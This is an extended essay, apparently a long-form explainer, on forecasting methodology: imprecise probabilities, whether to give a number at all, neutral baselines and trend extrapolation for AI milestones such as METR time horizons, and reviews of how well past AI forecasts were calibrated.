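The philosopher James Joyce thinks that a precise 50 percent is the wrong belief about a coin of unknown bias. Someone who treats every bias as equally likely has to accept oddly exact conclusions, such as a 17/101 chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is very slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about a coin can justify this. He would represent the person's state of mind with a set of probabilities, and a forecaster could report the lowest and highest.

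A defender of single probabilities can reply that forecasters who use them can already distinguish the two coins. The forecaster gave both rivers a 50 percent chance of flooding, but she would revise one forecast much more than the other after a flood. She could report that difference by adding a range for the second river's long-run flood rate. That range would be an ordinary forecast of a quantity people could eventually measure, whereas Joyce's range describes beliefs that the evidence leaves open, and there may be no true value for it to contain.

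A range can also be so wide that evidence doesn't narrow it. If the forecaster allows every possible starting belief about the unknown coin, her range for the next toss runs from 0 to 100 percent. It still does after ten heads in a row, because some of those starting beliefs are so strong that ten tosses hardly change them. To learn anything, she has to exclude the strongest beliefs, but if she is completely ignorant about the coin, she has no grounds for choosing a cutoff.

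In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga objected that probability ranges are a bad guide to betting. Suppose a person thinks the chance of some event is between 10 and 80 percent, and someone offers her two bets, one right after the other.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A has a positive expected value only if the probability is below 60 percent, and bet B only if it is above 40 percent. Her range includes probabilities at which each is a bad bet, so a permissive rule lets her refuse A and then B, even though she would be turning down a certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of the bets, because every probability is below 60 percent or above 40 percent.

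The obvious reply is that she should consider the bets together and not refuse both. Elga thinks this makes her choice about B depend on something irrelevant. If she has already refused A, she must accept B, but if nobody had offered her A, she could have refused B, even though B's prospects are the same in both cases. Defenders of ranges can accept this and say that people are allowed to make plans and stick to them. The objection does show that a range needs a decision rule. A council that hears "10 to 40 percent" still has to decide whether to buy sandbags that are worth the money only if the probability is above 22 percent.

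Scoring causes more trouble for a forecaster who wants to be accountable. The three obvious ways to apply the Brier score to a range all reward the wrong thing. If the tester scores the midpoint, the width doesn't matter, so "20 to 80" and "50" get the same score. If the tester scores the point in the range closest to the outcome, "0 to 100" always gets a perfect score. If the tester scores the point furthest from the outcome, the forecaster does best by giving a single number. A forecaster whose honest range was 20 to 80 percent, and who wanted the best worst-case score, would report 50.

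Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for probability ranges in the way that the Brier score is for single probabilities. They also found a strictly proper method that gives more than one number and uses the second only to break ties on the first. That helps somewhat in theory, but it would be hard to run a forecasting tournament that way.

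People don't seem to mind giving ranges. In *Capturing richer information*, participants who answered a survey by drawing ellipses, whose width showed their uncertainty, rated the format 4.18 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.35 for letting them communicate what they meant. But it is hard to hold forecasters accountable for the width of their ranges, because one who says "10 to 90 percent" about everything will almost never be wrong. A tester should therefore also ask for a single probability and score that.

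### Giving no number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate this probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, but no past events are similar enough. They can derive it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no theory of AI is good enough. Or they can use their judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard the result as a guess that looks like a measurement.

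Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating rare disasters. This is their strongest argument, because nobody can build a record of forecasting extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Nobody can settle that disagreement by counting outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

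The usual reply is that governments can't avoid the judgement by refusing to put a number on it. A council that spends $22,000 to prevent $100,000 of damage is acting as though the chance of a flood is at least 22 percent. A government that delays an AI system for safety reasons is also assuming that the danger is large enough to justify the delay. Scott Alexander, who gave extinction a 33 percent chance in his argument with Cowen, has also written that a probability doesn't have to describe how much information lies behind it, which people can explain separately.

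The reply is right about decisions that depend on the size of the risk. It is a weaker objection to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour, since a measure that is worthwhile at both 0.38 percent and 3 percent doesn't require anyone to choose between them. But checking whether a measure is worthwhile across that range still requires numbers, at least for the two ends.

Readers who are given no probability also have to guess one. In October 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, researchers asked public-health experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10 percent. Technology experts attending the same meeting gave higher figures, and *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. A 10 percent chance of a deadly pandemic is a good reason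 to worry, but people who weren't given the number couldn't work it out from how worried the experts were.

The case for allowing "don't know" is stronger in surveys of the public. Waters (2021) argues in *Dismissing “Don’t Know” Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items Threatens the Validity* that people who choose it may be accurately reporting how little they know, and that researchers shouldn't discard their answers. Without that option, these people may answer 50 instead.

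If a tester scores only the questions that forecasters answer, those who publish predictions can improve their record by skipping the hard ones, as climate forecasters could by using the equal-chances label. The tester can prevent this by counting the base rate as the forecaster's answer whenever they decline to give one, and by reporting how often they decline. This works for river forecasts, but for human extinction from AI, people would first have to agree on a base rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument from the fact that they can't.

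## What is the neutral forecast for an AI milestone?

A milestone question asks whether an AI system will reach a defined capability or score by a given date. Just as 50/50 can't be neutral for both the 2030 and 2034 deadlines, it can't be neutral for every target score, because a high score is harder to reach than a low one. A forecaster would do better to start by counting the years in which researchers tried and failed, looking up how often similar questions have resolved yes, or assuming that the current trend will continue.

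### Eight years without success

With every success rate equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a chance of

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

After eight failures, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a one in ten chance of success. The rule requires countable attempts, and work on a milestone seldom divides into them. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts the decade as one attempt gives the next decade a 33 percent chance of an earthquake. Her assistant counts ten yearly attempts and gets 48 percent. They disagree because, before seeing any data, she gave a decade a 50 percent chance of an earthquake and he gave it 91 percent.

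Sevilla and Erdil replace the attempts with a constant yearly rate, λ, at which the chance of t years without success is e^(−λt). They first weight the possible rates by 1/λ, as in Jaynes's solution for the cube factory, so that it doesn't matter whether someone measures time in days or years. But where nobody has yet succeeded, this gives future success no chance at all. Their repair is to add one imaginary success, which amounts to treating all rates as equally likely. The chance of no success in the next T years is then

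∫ e^(−λ(t+T)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + T),

with both integrals running over all rates above zero. The chance of success is therefore

T/(t + T).

If the milestone has not been reached after eight years of attempts, this gives a probability of 1/9, or 11 percent, for the next year and 20 percent for the next two. The probability reaches 50 percent only for a window of eight years, which is as long as the wait so far.

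The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's method gives the same formula if someone asks the question at a random moment between the first attempts and success. People rarely choose the moment at random, because they tend to write milestone questions when a new benchmark appears or an old goal starts to look close. The formula also assumes that we know when the attempts began and that the chance of success is the same every year, although spending on AI research has grown enormously. Three months after a benchmark's publication, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of success within a year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly in such cases, where the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

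Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* raises a different objection. Laplace used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun would rise, given 5,000 years of sunrises, but the possibilities that it always rises or never rises deserved extra weight from the start. Similarly, a few AI milestones will be reached by the first system that anyone seriously tries, and a few can't be reached at all because the answer key contains mistakes.

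Laplace's rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the first time step 50 percent, according to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lets the forecaster choose that number. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic model, in which each calendar year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster supplies the chance for the first year and a number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one imaginary success and a first-year chance of f, the chance for the next year after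 n failed years is

1/(1/f + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where f is one half. The table counts 65 failed years, from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to the end of 2020. The first-year chances are illustrative.

| Chance given to the first year | Implied chance of 65 failed years | Chance of success, 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
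| 1 in 100 | 60% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 1.5% |

In 1956, Laplace's rule would have made AGI by 2020 look almost certain. Davidson also counted researcher-years and computing power as attempts, which raises the estimate because both have grown faster than the number of years elapsed. His central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was about 8 percent, and other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

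A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same explainer on LessWrong, called the approach useless because there was never a clear-cut first attempt at AGI. Another replied that Davidson had relaxed the assumption of separate yearly attempts and found that it made little difference, since the result depends mostly on the first-year chance. The second reader thus defended the arithmetic but conceded that a judgement about comparable research goals largely determines the answer. The method is still useful because it gives a starting point that doesn't depend on how impressive the latest system seems, and anyone who disputes it can name the number they would change.

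### How often do questions resolve yes?

A forecaster who knows only that a question has been posted on a forecasting site can start from the share of past questions there that resolved yes. On Metaculus, where people forecast for reputation, that share was historically about 30 percent, according to co-founder Anthony Aguirre, whom Dubrawski quotes in a forum comment. Aguirre added that it had jumped to 54 percent in the four months since 1 March, and to 62 percent on questions about the pandemic. In response to *Which percentage of Metaculus questions resolving in Q1 2019 will resolve positively* (hzds, 2018), forecasters predicted 26 percent, but the actual share for that quarter was 17.5 percent.

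*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a still lower share, 12 percent, resolving yes in a sample of 200 questions that ForecastBench took from such sites. The share was 11 percent for questions from the betting site Polymarket and 18 percent for those from Manifold, where users write their own questions. Three of the 20 Metaculus questions resolved yes, which is compatible with a long-run rate from about 3 to 38 percent.

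Most of the prediction markets in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) opened at a default price of 50 percent, and fewer than half resolved yes. The share that resolved yes was 4.8 percentage points below the average opening price for markets about the creator's own goals and 7.6 points below it for other markets. The default price was therefore too high on average.

These rates vary so much partly because they depend on how people write questions. On the exchange Kalshi, one event can have several markets, one for each possible outcome. If ten candidates compete for a prize, at least nine markets resolve no. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes choosing one market at random from each event, which stops large events from dominating the data. But a market chosen from a ten-candidate event still has at most a one in ten chance of resolving yes.

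For AI milestones, the neutral forecast depends most on how the question writer chooses the threshold. Suppose the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year is 62 percent. If a writer asked whether it would reach 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, two of the five questions resolve yes, but if the writer asked only about 70, 80 and 90, none do. In a fast-moving field, many questions will resolve yes if the writer always sets the threshold just above the current record. Tournament organisers often want questions that divide opinion, so they look for a threshold that seems about as likely as not to be reached. When the writer does this well, 50 percent is a reasonable starting forecast, because the threshold reflects the writer's knowledge.

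Whether a question resolves yes also depends on its wording. Most of the yes-or-no questions in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* asked whether some development would occur, but three resolved yes if it did *not*, so the analyst had to flip them. Deadlines create another distortion. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes in 2027, but it can't resolve no until 2030. If 100 such questions are open and 20 of the events happen by 2027, someone who counts the resolved questions that year will find 20 yeses and zero nos. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect in 2,018 Metaculus events. Including events with deadlines after the data collection raised the observed frequency by 1.47 points, given the forecasts. The effect could be much larger for AI questions with distant deadlines. A forecaster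 can avoid it by counting only questions whose deadlines have passed.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* tests a baseline of this kind, which starts each question at the yes rate of earlier questions in the same categories, adjusted by Laplace's rule. Metaculus forecasters did much better. That isn't surprising, because a category's yes rate doesn't reflect how far away the threshold is.

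### Where the trend leads

A trend does take account of that distance. The best-known one for AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the human time. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 80 percent. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone.

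*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50 percent horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR describes the trend for the 80 percent horizon as very similar.

On 20 April 2026, the best published 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the end of the year was 8.4 months away. If the horizon doubles every d months, then by the end of the year it reaches

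1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours.

A seven-month doubling time gives about 3.4 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of the recent pace, 4.2 months, gives about 6.

That April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel the same question. The resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The expert median matches the seven-month trend, but this doesn't show that the experts extrapolated it. The median expert also gave even odds that a system would reach 8 hours by 2030. The seven-month trend reaches 8 hours in September 2027 and the faster one in February 2027, so no constant doubling time from 1.5 hours produces both expert medians. In their forecast for 8 hours, the experts leaned towards slower progress than either trend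 implies.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The published record had doubled in 18 days, but the systems had probably improved more gradually. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system and often takes longer to publish, so the 1.5-hour record was probably out of date when the survey opened. Forecasters who start from published records should allow for that delay.

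To get a probability from a trend, she also needs to know how far results tend to stray from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of doublings by the end of the year follows a bell curve centred on the trend, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings above 1.5 hours. The seven-month trend gives 1.2 doublings by the end of the year, so the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre and the chance of reaching it is about 6 percent. The 4.2-month trend gives 2.0 doublings, which raises the chance to about 30 percent.

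The next table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. The last column uses the time without success since 2019, the year of the first systems in METR's series.

| 80% horizon by 31 December 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months | Time without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 hours | 60% | 89% | 9% |
| At least 4 hours | 39% | 77% | 9% |
| At least 6 hours | 16% | 50% | 9% |
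| At least 8 hours | 6% | 30% | 9% |

Counting failures gives every threshold a probability of 9 percent, including the 3-hour threshold, which a system passed within three weeks. The rule has no way to account for the record already being halfway to it. Forecasting from the trend gives 50 percent for only one threshold, the one that falls on the trend line.

The forecast also depends on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, the two chances for 8 hours rise from 6 and 30 percent to 16 and 36 percent. A forecaster can estimate the spread by projecting the trend eight months ahead from various past dates and measuring how far each projection would have missed.

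When a new record appears, refitting the trend line to all the systems gives the new one some weight without treating its score as exact. Restarting the trend from the record gives it too much weight, because the system that sets a record is more likely than others to have had a lucky measurement. If the trend restarts from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the two doubling times lead to about 6.7 and 11 hours by the end of the year, and the chances of reaching 8 hours rise to 37 and 73 percent.

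### Which stretch of the record?

The forecaster's choice of period moved the probability of reaching 8 hours from 6 percent to 30 percent. Recent data suggest fast growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024, a doubling every 7.6 months, to tenfold a year now, a doubling every 3.6 months. A long record can hide a real change, as an outdated climate base period can, but with a short record a few noisy measurements can look like a trend.

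Horizon estimates are quite noisy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 26 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. The newest systems influence a short trend most, and they are the hardest to measure because they solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

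Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 systems' results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

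This affects the 8-hour question. Counting back from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the 80 percent horizon passed 30 minutes in about October 2025 at the faster rate, or May 2025 at the slower one. Much of a trend fitted to that horizon since 2024 would therefore cover the easy stretch below 30 minutes, while the rise from 1.5 to 8 hours is entirely above it. That is a good reason to doubt the 30 percent forecast, but a forecaster in April couldn't have known it because Fithian published in October.

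Other evidence suggests that the acceleration was real. In November 2026, METR reported on AI research at Anthropic after an 11-week investigation. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's systems had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These scores come from an index of many benchmarks, so they don't depend on time horizons alone. However, they cover only one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions.

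A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up still has to decide whether it will stay fast. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error on tasks, and argues that the boost will fade once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget. An explanation like this is more useful than a better-fitting trend line because it predicts when the recent trend will stop applying.

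The shape of the trend matters less over eight months than over several years. METR found in 2025 that steady doubling fitted the record much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the data show no slowing yet and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. So the record supports using steady doubling for the next few months, but we can't tell from it whether growth will have levelled off by 2035.

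A forecaster can compare long and short periods with the same exercise that gives her the spread, then use the one that would have produced smaller errors in the past. If neither is clearly better, she can average their probabilities, which with equal weights gives an 18 percent chance of reaching 8 hours. She should choose the period before she sees what probability it implies for her question. Otherwise she can shift her forecast by as much as 24 percentage points and still call it neutral.

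### When a benchmark stops being an indicator

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most benchmarks can't show a long-term trend because AI systems soon learn to ace them, and their harder replacements use different scales. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, but that scale also has an upper limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

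If a system that can handle 20-hour tasks and one that can handle 60-hour tasks both solve nearly everything in a task set, a near-perfect score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any question that depends on the difference. The score still separates strong systems from weak ones, but it isn't evidence that progress has slowed. The forecaster can extend the last trend the tasks could measure, with more uncertainty for the time since then.

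The 8-hour question may run into this limit. METR reads a system's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons from the same fitted curve, and the 50 percent horizon is longer. A system with an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours could easily have a 50 percent horizon of more than 16 hours, where METR no longer trusts the measurement.

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone writing a question about METR's figure now has to specify which set of tasks counts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as both improving fast and getting harder to measure.

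Revising a benchmark can change forecasts even if the AI systems stay the same. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 systems using a larger set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, lists the switch to the new version among the reasons it shortened its timelines that spring, along with data from newer systems. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers would need to know how much of that shift came from the benchmark revision.

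Flawed benchmarks are harder to deal with than saturated ones, because they keep producing plausible numbers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

How much this matters depends on the forecast question. If it resolves on METR's published figure, the forecaster has to predict a result that includes the unrealistic tasks, so the trend in that figure is still her best baseline. If the question is whether AI will replace software engineers, the figure is only an indicator, and Witkin's criticisms make it a considerably weaker one.

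A constant error in measured ability distorts a trend forecast less than a growing one. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR finding about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. One system's horizon was about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged the repairs, but about 8 minutes when the software's maintainers did. If tests always overstated the horizon by that factor of six, the measured doubling time would still be correct. At the seven-month rate, real ability would lag the chart by about a year and a half. But if developers' training data increasingly contain the benchmark's answers, the error grows and the trend is wrong too. According to the comment, OpenAI found both flawed tests and exposed solutions in this benchmark and no longer considers it a good measure.

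Measurements from real work help show how much a benchmark leaves out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete tasks from the company's own research without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose quickly, from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, but remained far below 80 percent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmark extrapolations overstate both the length of the real research tasks AI can do and how fast that length is growing. For a question about real research, OpenAI's data are a better basis than METR's, though they cover only seven months rather than seven years. They also come from one company, which estimated both the success rates and the human times.

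AI systems' judgement may diverge even further from the trend. In its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A forecaster can't predict when AI will choose good research directions simply by extrapolating from software tasks that a computer can grade.

The AI Futures Project's original model relied on METR's time horizons, but by August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also used revenue and how much AI speeds up developers' work. The project's timelines barely changed. Using several imperfect indicators that fail for different reasons is safer than using one, but a forecaster has to watch for overlap, since a rising benchmark score can attract customers and so raise revenue.

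### Writing the forecast down

A single percentage hides all these choices, but four entries are enough to show them: the baseline, its source, the lean from the baseline and the reason for the lean. The table lists these entries for the 8-hour question as of 20 April 2026 and for a goal that researchers have pursued for eight years without measurable progress.

| | 80% horizon of 8 hours by the end of 2026 | First success within a year |
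|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6% | 11% |
| Source | Record of 1.5 hours, doubling every 7 months as since 2019; assumed spread of 0.8 doublings | Eight years without success, at a constant unknown rate |
| Lean | 12 points up, to 18% | None |
| Reason | Half the weight on the faster recent trend | No indicator with a track record |

Both forecasts are far below 50 percent, but only the second is neutral. A reader who thinks the recent trend will last can give it full weight and report 30 percent. Another who learns that the April record was out of date can recalculate the baseline, then check whether the reason for the lean still applies. If the forecaster had written only "18 percent", neither reader would know what to change.

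## Have forecasts of AI milestones been calibrated?

The largest early set of AI milestone forecasts is from 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

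| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. If they always came together, the chance could be as high as the smallest number in each column, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The forecasters underestimated AI progress, but four surprises with a shared cause are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

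The superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

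Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The result still supports starting from a trend. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the results are less useful for deciding which group to trust.

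### Five problems out of fifteen

The Institute now surveys a standing panel, launched in June 2025 according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In November and December 2025, it asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. The best system had solved none of them when the *LiveCodeBench Pro* paper introduced the test. The median expert forecast that the best score on these problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030.

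The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33 percent or higher, even if models score lower on later problem sets.

However, a reader noted in a comment that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four systems had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. A system that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5 percent of the time, and would do so at least once in four sets of that size about 18 percent of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a question that counts the best score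 on any set will tend to resolve above the systems' typical ability.

A new system also came close to the panel's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80 percent time horizon while that survey was still open. Both surprises were in the same direction, partly because a record can only rise. Before the deadline, only forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong. The Olympiad question has the same bias.

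### One year, all the deadlines

The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey that avoids this problem because every question has the same deadline. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the first survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. Most respondents said they had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample was far from representative of experts.

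The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected. The starting scores include those of o3, a system OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
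| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

On average, scores rose 15 percent more than respondents expected. The standard error of that average is 19 percentage points even if the benchmarks are independent, and without Cybench, scores rose on average almost exactly as much as expected. So these forecasts show no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

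The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because it combines two groups of forecasts whose errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast before o3's announcement was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10 percent above it.

Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error on Cybench in the explanations that some respondents gave. Some judged the test to be hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these might suggest that their systems were dangerous.

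The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for systems acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50 percent, but three questions are too few to show much about calibration. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would happen about 12 percent of the time.

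### A wrong median or a narrow range?

The survey's largest forecasting errors were on two questions about AI's wider effects. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

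Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error remains.

A median can be wrong without the forecaster being overconfident. If she says $16 billion but gives an 80 percent range of $8 billion to $35 billion, the result is well within it. A persistent error in the median can be corrected by shifting it in the other direction, while ranges that are too narrow need to be wider on both sides. In this survey, predicting larger effects would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the one about public concern, whereas wider ranges would have helped with both.

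Some respondents gave 80 percent ranges as well as medians. On the five benchmarks, 81 percent of these ranges contained the result, which looks like excellent calibration. The share was only 58 percent for revenue and 73 percent for public concern.

But these percentages don't measure calibration in the usual way, because everyone answering a question is forecasting the same outcome. If all respondents gave the same range, either every range would contain the outcome or none would. Even a calibrated group can expect about one outcome in five to fall outside its ranges. The survey collected 906 ranges for only seven outcomes, which is too few to tell whether the ranges were generally too narrow.

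The forecasting site Metaculus provides better evidence of overconfidence. In May 2023, it published an analysis of 88 resolved AI questions that asked for a date or a quantity, using the Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The community's forecasts scored 0.096, much better than the 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. In a comment on the analysis, one of the analysts said the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

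Metaculus also publishes a version of its forecasts that gives more weight to people with good records and makes the result more extreme. This version did slightly worse than the plain community forecast on the 88 questions, but better on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, with a Brier score of 0.182 instead of 0.207. The adjustment can therefore help with one kind of question and hurt with another, though its two parts may have had separate effects.

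Metaculus defends the community's score of 0.207 by comparing it with 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent, as it recommends to forecasters who have no idea. Always forecasting the base rate is a harder test. If 30 percent of the AI questions resolved yes, as Anthony Aguirre estimated for the whole site, saying 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community. If 40 percent resolved yes, the base rate would have scored 0.24. The comparison with 50 percent therefore doesn't show how much the community knew about AI beyond how often such questions resolve yes.

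Metaculus then simulated the outcomes on the assumption that its community's probabilities were correct. The score was worse than the actual 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, so a calibrated community might get that score. Metaculus says it doesn't have enough information to conclude that its community is badly calibrated, but it doesn't claim perfect calibration either. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* quotes a score of 0.126 for Metaculus questions in general. The AI questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have been worse at them.

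### Sixty-five percent of what?

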